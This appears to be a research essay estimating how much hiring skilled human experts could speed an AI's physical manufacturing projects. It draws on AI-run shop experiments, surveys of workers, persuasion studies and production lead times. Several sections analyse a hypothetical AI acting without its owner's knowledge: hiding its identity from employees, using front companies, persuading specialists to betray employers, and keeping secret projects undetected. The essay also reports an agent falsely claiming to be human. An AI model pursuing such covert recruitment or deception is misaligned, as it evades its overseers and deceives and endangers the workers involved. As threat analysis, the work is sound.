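An earlier experiment suggests that some of these faults will become less common. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For a second phase, the two companies gave it a better model and tools for tracking customers and stock. According to The Next Web, the shop's revenue then improved and it lost money in far fewer weeks, even though it had expanded to New York and London.

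Because the model and the tools changed together, nobody can tell which helped more. The tools alone might have prevented some of Luna's mistakes. A few lines of software could count late arrivals and send a message after the third, and a list of the café's equipment would have ruled out the eggs. An advanced AI that knew it tended to forget could write such software itself.

Better models still have some weaknesses in judgment. Anthropic found the later Claudius worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked another vending-machine agent, set up with Andon Labs' help, into giving away its whole stock. An AI with this weakness could lose a lot of money to a supplier who exaggerated the quality of a casting, or to a recruit who invented experience.

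Developers also test long-term management in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent has to manage stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is the average of five such years. A high score shows that a model can stay on course over a long period, which Luna struggled to do. But because the customers and suppliers are simulated, it doesn't show that the model could manage a person in a real workshop.

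Other faults have more to do with not being there. The table separates the two as far as the evidence allows.

| Problem | What would probably help |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rules, rotas and past orders | Better memory, or ordinary software that keeps count |
| Buying things the premises can't use | A record of the equipment, and a habit of asking staff first |
| Excusing every lapse | Different training, since current models already vary in strictness |
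| Trusting impostors and bad bargains | Better models, though this fault has persisted through one upgrade |
| Closing when no employee is available | A person who can come in at short notice |
| Missing faults that a camera can't show | Sensors, measuring equipment or a trusted person on site |

Luna had to close the shop when all of its employees were away, whereas a human owner could have stood behind the counter. Better reasoning would not have changed that. Luna could have hired more people than it needed so that somebody was always available, which is easy with shop assistants but expensive with scarce specialists.

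Inspection is harder to arrange from a distance. A security camera can show when a fitter arrives, but not whether oil will stay between two surfaces after a year of use. Instruments would give the AI some of this information, and a human foreman could supply more. The AI would then have to judge the foreman, who might hide his own mistakes. Employers who rarely visit their factories have the same difficulty, so it needn't prevent an AI from running a factory. But a good foreman may be among the first experts the AI has to find.

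### What nobody has tried

None of these agents had to recruit scarce specialists. Luna and Mona needed shop assistants and baristas, whom they could find through ordinary job advertisements and replace if any left. A company that wants an experienced fitter may find only a few candidates, most of them already employed. It might have to spend months persuading one to join, and it couldn't dismiss that person for lateness without stopping the work.

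The jobs also weren't dangerous and didn't require precision. When Mona bought the wrong tomatoes, the mistake cost little and the staff noticed it within days. By contrast, heavy castings can crush people, and an error of a few hundredths of a millimetre can ruin a slideway. Andon Market had at most three employees at the time of the dismissal, so it also isn't evidence of how an agent would coordinate the dozens of people and suppliers that production would need. None of the agents had to learn a skill from its staff well enough to teach it to others.

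Finally, a human-run company supported each of the two businesses. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and legally employs the staff there. It reviewed the dismissal and answered Luna's questions, and it says it would have intervened if a decision had been illegal or unethical. An AI that operated openly could get similar support from its owner, but one acting without its owner's knowledge would need someone else to sign contracts for it and would have no one to remind it to check its own rules.

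## Whether skilled people would work for an AI, knowingly or not

Whether an experienced fitter would accept a job from an AI depends on the pay, who he thinks is making the offer, and what he would be asked to do.

### Taking orders from an AI

In a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults, 15% said they would be willing to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 80% said they would be unwilling (Quinnipiac University, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Blue-collar workers, the group closest to fitters, were slightly more willing (16%) than white-collar workers (11%). The question was hypothetical and didn't mention pay.

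If 16% of fitters would accept, an AI could still hire a few of them in a large country. Hiring people who already work together would be harder. If a fitter, his machinist and his inspector each had a 16% chance of accepting and decided independently, all three would accept about 0.4% of the time (0.16³). The true figure is probably higher, because colleagues influence each other and high pay would win some people over, but one refusal can still leave the team incomplete.

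People seem to mind an AI manager less when they have one than when they imagine one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment on MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Those with an AI manager didn't differ significantly from those with a human one in performance, motivation or how fairly they felt treated. Yet people surveyed by the same researchers strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In five other studies, people who took instructions from a manager based on GPT-3, an early language model, reported lower status and more negative emotions. Status may matter more to a master craftsman than to someone doing ten-minute tasks. An AI could reduce this problem by putting a human foreman in charge of the workshop.

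A less obvious risk is that employees who know their employer is an AI will argue with it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone was talking to a language model, but the researchers told some of them that it was a human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, because they believed an AI's opinion was fixed and saw little point in disputing it.

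Interviews in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) support this. Workers whose tasks came from an AI system felt that its instructions were presumed correct, and they had fewer chances to question them or negotiate exceptions. Others ignored the system, which frustrated their managers. Both reactions would be a problem for an AI that lacks practical knowledge, because it needs a fitter to tell it when an instruction is wrong, as the baristas did about the eggs. It would therefore have to ask for objections and visibly act on them.

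### What employees would teach an AI

An employee can do good work for an AI and still not want to teach it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support workers, which raised productivity by 15% on average in a group of more than 5,000, with novices gaining most. But the article also warns that people start to withhold knowledge when they expect an employer to use it against them.

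Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources would share their know-how. Each handled a realistic problem from their own field, such as a private complaint about a manager, and explained their reasoning. Software then turned their answers into a reusable guide, and they decided whether to let others in an organisation use the material. Of the 31 people asked about use by human professionals, 30 agreed, compared with 23 of the 30 asked about use by AI systems. People in the AI group worried about losing control of their knowledge and being replaced. Both groups were small, and none of the participants did manual work.

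Most of them did agree to share, though, and a larger experiment also found reluctance rather than refusal. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) showed 1,039 American workers a short video about what AI can do at work. One version added that employers can train such systems on records of their employees' work. People who saw that version said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to leave their work undocumented. Among those with useful information in private messages or AI chats, willingness to share any of it with their employer was about 6% lower. The workers only reported what they would do, and a video is a weaker warning than seeing an AI learn your own job.

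Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding is rational, using a model in which an employer and its workers bargain over pay in two periods. What a worker reveals in the first period, *k*₁, trains an AI that can produce output worth α(*k*₁) in the second period without the worker. In a simplified version with one worker who has no other job offer, the second-period wage is

*w*₂ = β × (*k*₂ − α(*k*₁)),

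where *k*₂ is the value of what the worker contributes in the second period, and β is the worker's share of what the employer gains by keeping them. Suppose *k*₂ is $100,000 and β is one half. If the AI has learned nothing, the wage is $50,000. If it can already produce $60,000 of output alone, the wage falls to $20,000.

The model also suggests that an AI could buy knowledge cheaply when many workers know the same things, because it could learn from whoever asks for least, which weakens the others' bargaining power. In the extreme case, where one worker's knowledge fully replaces another's, workers who sell their data individually get none of the gains from the AI. A specialist with few equals could charge much more. Someone about to retire has no future wage to protect, which may be another reason the Shenzhen lithography project found retired engineers attractive.

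An AI employer could also pay for teaching in advance or promise several years' work. Incentives other than money may help too, since participants in Song's study expected to share more if they received credit and kept some control. Cullen's registered trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, should give better evidence because it observes real employees of a large consulting firm as they train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them can earn recognition and chances of promotion for doing so. The trial began in July 2026 and runs until July 2027.

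### Working for an AI without knowing it

For short jobs, people often can't tell who is hiring them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 listings from RentAHuman, the site where AI agents post errands. At least 99 were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary web page. The site's records labelled nearly every poster as human, including all 99 of these, so workers couldn't use the label to tell whether an AI was hiring them. The typical listing offered $25 and drew 29 applications, so many people will evidently do an errand for an employer they know nothing about.

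A fitter would spend months on the job, and to do it well he would have to ask what the machine is for, how heavy the parts it cuts will be and who will maintain it. He would also talk to the foundry and call former colleagues when he has an unexpected problem with a casting, and they would ask where he works now. If he can't give a convincing answer, they may tell him less, because people share know-how more freely with those they trust, as Collins found with the laser builders. Secrecy can also fail inside the project, as when the engineer in Shenzhen recognised former colleagues who were using false names.

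Managers who never appear in person would arouse suspicion even if they were human. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) paired some participants with another person for a text chat and truthfully told them that their partner was human. Afterwards, only 64% of those who had received advice believed that their partner was human. An employee who dealt with a manager only in writing might well have similar doubts, but if employees often doubt human managers too, their suspicion doesn't show which employers are AIs.

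The number of employees also matters. If each of *m* employees has a chance *h* of working out the truth in any month, independently of the others, the chance that nobody has done so after *t* months is

(1 − *h*)^(*m* × *t*).

Nobody has measured *h*. If it were 1%, three employees would have an even chance of all staying unaware for about 23 months, but with 20 employees that period would fall to about three and a half months. On these assumptions, a few specialists might finish a prototype without finding out, while a production workforce would probably find out within a year.

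Human organisations have kept such secrets much longer. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines. Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), in the Washington Post, describes how the agencies had the company sell weakened machines to foreign governments. The CIA kept its share until 2018, and most employees never knew who owned the company. But Crypto AG was an established business with real customers, and its staff could meet their managers, a few of whom knew the secret. Some of its engineers became suspicious because they understood the machines well enough to notice odd weaknesses. Skilled staff at an AI's front company might likewise notice designs or orders that didn't fit its stated business.

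Workers who discovered that their employer was an AI wouldn't always quit. Luna told some applicants that it was an AI only when they asked, and people still took the jobs. A fitter doing legal work for good wages might also stay. He would have more reason to leave if the company had lied to him about the purpose of the work. Even if he stayed, he might stop volunteering what he knew.

### Persuading someone to betray an employer

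The best evidence that AI might talk people into things against their interests comes from experiments on persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the most demanding ones, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In one, participants chatted by text either with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

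People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had chatted about something unrelated. This was more than three times the 6.6 pence increase among those who talked to a canvasser. When participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the effects of both the AI and the canvassers were no longer detectable.

In related experiments on political opinions, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced, including a group of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points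 to 1.9. Its lead was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Specialists know their own job and employer very well, so an AI would have fewer new facts to offer them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower and less obvious approach. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing this. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

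An AI that wanted to persuade someone to betray an employer couldn't easily hide that intention, because asking for the employer's secrets would reveal it. This could make the AI less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain in which a chatbot was less persuasive when people learned that it intended to persuade them.

AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour. But the results depend on the task. In Maier's experiment, people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They found an AI adviser more trustworthy and convincing than a human one, yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40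 with no advice. These differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The AI was told to advise rather than persuade, so the experiment didn't test how persuasive it could be.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that the large persuasive effects found in experiments haven't appeared in the real world. That is a reasonable objection for elections, where many people are looking for such effects, but it has little bearing on suborning, which both sides would try to hide. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments mainly measured persuasion, while suborning often relies on deceit or pressure.

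Betraying an employer is also very different from giving away part of a £1 bonus. The donors had just received the money from the researchers, the cause was respectable, and the decision took seconds. An engineer who sells secrets risks his career and possibly prison, and he has to keep choosing to continue. At any point he can change his mind, confide in his wife or report the approach. An effect that disappears within five months would be little use to an AI that needed his help for two years.

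Research on spies suggests that recruiters often find people who are already willing. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, found that two-thirds of the American spies who began after 1990 had volunteered. About 80% received no payment, and divided loyalties had become a more common motive. An AI could offer plenty of money, but it has no homeland to attract loyalty, and people can't volunteer to work for it if its existence is secret.

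Such arrangements can last for years before a trail left by the spy or his handlers exposes them. Aldrich Ames of the CIA volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1985. Investigators later matched his bank deposits to his meetings with Soviet officials and arrested him in 1994. The FBI identified one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, as a spy after a former Russian intelligence officer sold it material from Hanssen's file. Both men supplied documents and names, which are much easier to hand over than a skill.

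States have also hired strangers online for sabotage. In March 2024, men working for Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. The organiser, Dylan Earl, was a young drug dealer Wagner had recruited online. Police arrested him within weeks, and a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. The case shows that a distant employer can find people willing to commit a serious crime. But setting a fire takes almost no training, so the case is weak evidence that the same employer could get a skilled engineer to do months of careful illegal work.

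### Small fields, watchful employers and legal names

In a narrow field, an AI might run out of people to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that a speciality has 300 experts, one in 100 would betray an employer for an unknown buyer, and one in 20 would report the approach. The AI would have to approach 100 people, a third of the field, to expect one recruit, and the chance that none of them reported it would be about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). An employer that recruits openly can approach all 300, because a refusal does it no harm.

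Employers also notice when important people leave, especially several at once. They can raise an employee's pay, hold them to a notice period or go to court. TSMC sued Liang Mong Song after he went to work for its rival Samsung. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, but he had already been there for several years, and he later brought his engineers to SMIC. Such lawsuits can come too late to keep knowledge from reaching a competitor. They are a bigger threat to a front company, since a court can ask who owns it.

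An employer needs a person or company that can sign contracts, hold a bank account and pay taxes. If an AI acted without its owner's knowledge, whoever filled this role could stop the payments or keep the money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists other open questions about AI agents hiring people, including which country's law applies, whether workers have given informed consent, and who is liable when an agent's instructions are unlawful or dangerous. Liability matters more in a machine shop than in online work, because a heavy casting can kill someone. Insurers, safety inspectors and careful fitters would want to know who was responsible for the workshop.

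## How much time recruitment would save

Even if enough skilled people take the job, they can speed up only the part of a project that was slow because nobody knew how to do it. Suppose missing know-how causes a share *s* of the delay, and hiring makes that part go *k* times as fast. The fraction of the delay that remains is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*.

Suppose a project would take six years with inexperienced staff, and missing know-how accounts for 40% of that time (*s* = 0.4). If recruits make that part four times as fast (*k* = 4), the project would take 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of the original time, or 4.2 years. If the AI acquired all the know-how instantly, the project would still take 3.6 years.

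Hiring can therefore halve a delay only if *s* is at least one half, and at exactly one half the know-how would have to arrive instantly. If recruits cut the know-how part of the delay to a quarter, *s* has to be at least two-thirds. If they only cut that part in half, missing know-how would have to cause the whole delay.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run when only part of it can be split among several processors. The economists Jones and Tonetti reason similarly about growth, arguing that the "weak links" among an economy's tasks limit its total output. In their calculations, productivity growth fell dramatically when automation stopped spreading to new tasks, even though machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Likewise, once an AI has hired excellent fitters, the foundry may become the step that limits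 its progress.

### Estimating the share

The time an experienced company takes to build a new plant roughly shows how much of the delay hiring can't remove. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years, including permits, and the companies that build such factories already employ the experts. If a newcomer would need eight years, missing know-how would explain at most about three and a half of them, so *s* would be about 0.44. An AI might take less time than the experienced companies if it planned the building or applied for permits faster.

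Some learning also doesn't delay the project, because it happens while the project is waiting for something else. If novices need two years of training and the factory takes three years to build, hiring experienced people won't make it open any sooner. But the novices can train during construction only if they have something to practise on, as the graduates in Shenzhen do with old lithography components.

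A single value of *k* also hides large differences between kinds of knowledge. A recruit can tell an AI in an afternoon which foundry to avoid, but can't do much to shorten the years it takes to train a new fitter. If recruitment cuts half of the know-how delay to a tenth and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole delay passes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5)), and the six-year project takes 4.9 years. Such an uneven speed-up is more likely in production, where the AI has to train new workers, than with a prototype that a few recruits can build themselves.

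### Trial and error

Much of the time lost to missing know-how goes into tests that fail. The time needed for trial and error is roughly

*N* × *L* / *P*,

where *N* is the number of test cycles, *L* is the length of each, and *P* is the number that run in parallel. In the six-year example, the know-how part lasts 2.4 years, which could be 12 tests of about ten weeks each, one after another. A recruit who already knows the results of nine of them leaves three, and that makes *k* equal to four.

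An expert mainly reduces *N*, by remembering what worked before and recognising familiar faults without another test. An expert can sometimes shorten *L* too, as the Russian physicist in Glasgow did by making his trial runs at a poorer vacuum. An AI planner also reduces *N*, by choosing the tests that rule out the most explanations, and it can analyse each result almost immediately. Spending money on more machines, materials and staff increases *P*.

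The time a recruit saves overlaps with the time the AI's own planning would save. If the AI could have cut the 12 tests to six by itself, a recruit who cuts them to three saves about seven months, compared with nearly 22 months if the AI had needed all 12. A more capable AI would therefore gain less from this part of an expert's knowledge. Spending more money doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the one before, so three such tests take 30 weeks however many machines the AI buys.

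Physics and biology set a minimum for *L*. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives examples in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A wafer of advanced chips takes about 90 days to go through a factory, the cell cultures that produce biological drugs take 30 to 60 days, and precast concrete takes two weeks to cure. Binder assumes advanced AI could make most manufacturing cycles about three times as fast, but he keeps the times for cell cultures and concrete unchanged.

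In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory is less optimistic about wafers. The engineer explains that a change at step 50 of the process may cause a defect at step 350, and that nobody understands these interactions well enough to simulate them. Leading factories have therefore needed one to two years of real production runs to get enough working chips from each wafer. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next wafers. Binder's threefold gain is plausible only to the extent that wafers spend the 90 days waiting for a free machine, because the chemical steps have to run for their full time.

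Experts save the most time where each test is slow. The Glasgow physicists could test about one way of hanging their sapphire per day, so an expert who spared them ten failures would have saved about ten days. Avoiding ten unnecessary wafer runs, done one after another, would save two and a half years.

### Waiting for buildings and equipment

Most of the remaining delay is construction and delivery. The table gives typical times in three industries, along with either the fastest known case or the time the work itself takes.

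| What the project needs | Usual time | Fast case, or time for the work itself | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary factory | 1–2 years | 168 days for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 1 |
| A data centre with over 100,000 AI chips | 1–2 years | 122 days for xAI's Colossus | Epoch AI |
| A leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | About 2 years to upgrade an existing one | Epoch AI |
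| A lithography machine from ASML | 12–18 months | 4–5 months to assemble | Epoch AI; the Samsung engineer |
| A large power transformer | About 2.5 years | About 3 months to make | Power Magazine; *The AI Industrial Explosion*, part 3 |

Most of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* puts the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The wait grew because many more customers wanted transformers, not because they became twice as hard to make. By mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited by Power Magazine.

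The wait is even longer for gas turbines, which a project would need if it built its own power station. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reports waits of three years or more. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives an industry-wide figure of five years. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031 in July 2026.

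A skilled fitter can't shorten any of these queues, but an AI could sometimes get a transformer sooner by paying another customer for an earlier place or buying a used one. That might save two years, more than the recruits saved in the six-year example. A recruit who knew the industry might help by finding out who had a spare. These deals would be harder for a project trying to stay hidden, because a stranger who offers double the usual price for a large transformer attracts attention.

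The fastest construction times are also a poor guide to how fast a hidden project could build. Tesla and xAI operated openly, so they could hire large contractors and deal with local officials. Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adds about a year to the time it takes to plan and build. If other industries follow a similar pattern, moving from a prototype to production could take an extra year or two, even for experts.

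### The tenfold estimate for AI-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold seems to imply that much larger savings are possible. In their note for Forethought, they multiply three gains:

- AI guidance makes each worker about twice as productive.
- Better planning and organisation make each firm about three times as productive.
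- Office workers who move into manual jobs double the manual workforce.

The product is 12, which they give as about ten. They think this could happen "within a few years".

The estimate of the first gain is based on studies of how much output varies among workers in the same firm. If output follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker, and only about one worker in 740 is that good. The estimate therefore assumes that advice from an AI could raise ordinary workers to that level. The estimate of the second gain is based on firms two standard deviations above the average, which studies found to be 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

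Multiplying the two gains may count some of the same advantage twice, since the best firms are probably better partly because they employ better workers. Machines also limit output in many industries. Steel mills and chemical plants already run day and night, so directing their workers better can't add much output. On the other hand, there may be more exceptional workers than a normal distribution predicts, and workers in poor countries may gain much more from good management than those in the mostly American data.

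Binder's third part gives a much lower estimate of the gain from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes about a third of the variation between plants to management, research, software and workers' education, all of which AI might supply. Closing that third of the gap would raise an average plant's output by about 12%, not 200%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Davidson and Hadshar looked at more exceptional firms and expected AI to improve other things besides these four. But the difference is so large that the tenfold figure looks closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

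For a single project, the third gain does not apply, because one employer can already hire as many people as it can pay. The other two gains multiply to six. If *k* is six instead of four, the six-year project takes 4.0 years instead of 4.2. AI direction would save more if it also sped up construction. If one of the remaining years were all building work, and the builders worked six times as fast, the project would finish another ten months sooner. The real saving would be smaller, because concrete needs time to set and deliveries take time to arrive.

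### An economy that doubles every year

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if machines did all the work. He used the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs. Using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann developed, he calculated that output could double about once a year if the economy reinvested everything it produced. The doubling time is still well under two years when he includes construction delays, and about 20 months if people consume half of the output.

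Binder's series uses a one-industry model to explain why construction delays become more important as growth speeds up. Suppose each unit of capital, such as a machine, produces *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*g*τ).

If *a* is 0.8 and there is no delay, *g* is 0.8 and the economy doubles in about ten months. With a delay of one year, *g* falls to 0.49 and the economy takes 17 months to double. If the machines become twice as productive with the same delay, so that *a* is 1.6, *g* rises only to 0.75 and the economy still takes 11 months to double. As with *s* and *k*, improving one part of the process brings diminishing gains while the delay in another part stays the same.

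Today's economy couldn't grow this fast at first, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation and roughly two more to double again. Even if the economy reinvested as much as it could, energy production wouldn't double in the first two years.

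Binder's calculation is useful here because it leaves out the know-how problem. It assumes that robots can already do every job people do, so any remaining delay comes from building and supplying things. It also assumes no new technology, although better technology could shorten the delay.

The Samsung engineer expects a much smaller gain in the chip industry. The engineer guesses that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would make production capacity for advanced chips grow by about 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%, even with humanoid robots. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of just over five. Part of the disagreement is about timing. The engineer considers the first two or three years, when existing suppliers still limit growth, while Binder describes an economy that is reorganized around making machinery. But the engineer's figure is a guess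 from experience, and Binder's depends on robots that can run a chip factory as well as its current staff and equipment do. The engineer also doubts that a shortage of technicians is the main obstacle, since some entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks. If the engineer is right, hiring more technicians would do little to speed up a new factory.

### More output and the first working machine

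An economy can double its output by making more copies of what it already makes. It gains a new capability only once the first copy works reliably, and the critical path determines when that happens. Ten workshops can make ten times as many lathes as one, but they don't finish their first lathe ten times sooner. A larger economy can pay for more parallel tests, which increases *P*, but tests that depend on one another still have to run in order. Doubling China's output of steel or cars, for example, would not bring its lithography project to commercial production much sooner.

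Conversely, one laboratory could develop an important new machine without visibly affecting national output. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues for this reason that economic growth is a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. It recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and what equipment they have, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. The one public example it gives is another analysis by Binder, of a minimal solar power system. With plenty of robot labour, the system could double in size in a matter of weeks, much faster than the economy as a whole. An AI might therefore save more time by choosing a design without slow steps than by hiring experts to do those steps well.

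Rapid growth could even delay an individual project. Binder expects that in the first years after full automation becomes possible, investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. An AI that needed an electrical transformer would then face more competition for one.

### Estimates for three settings

Nobody has measured *s* or *k* for an AI employer, so the ranges in the final table are judgments based on the closest human cases. The projects are hypothetical, and the goal of each is reliable operation, not just a prototype.

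In the first setting, an AI openly builds a machine-tool plant in a cooperative economy. It can recruit whole teams, which avoids much of the loss that people suffer when they move alone. It can also recruit while its equipment is on order. Hiring halves the delay only at the most favourable end of the range. If the AI bought a working company instead, it would skip most of the construction. Missing know-how could then cause nearly all of the remaining delay, as it did for the Glasgow physicists, and recruits could cut that much shorter delay by well over half.

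The second setting is a hidden project that orders everything from existing contractors. The project is much shorter because the contractors already have equipment and trained staff. A larger share of its delay therefore comes from not knowing how to make the parts work together. An expert could help with that, though less if the AI hides what the finished product is for.

A hidden project that needs new facilities has the most work to do and the fewest ways to speed it up. The AI has to acquire land, permits, power and specialised equipment without revealing why. Hiding the purpose makes these steps take longer, and know-how can't shorten them. Secrecy would also limit what recruits learned from each other, and a project with a production workforce would be hard to keep secret for more than six years.

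| Setting | Time without experienced people | Share due to missing know-how (*s*) | Speed-up from hiring (*k*) | Time saved | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open project in a cooperative economy | 6 years | 0.3–0.6 | 3–6 | 1.2–3 years (20–50%) | 3–4.8 years |
| Hidden project using existing contractors | 2 years | 0.4–0.7 | 1.5–3 | 3–11 months (13–47%) | 13–21 months |
| Hidden project that needs new facilities | 8 years | 0.2–0.4 | 1.3–2 | 4–19 months (5–20%) | 6.4–7.6 years |
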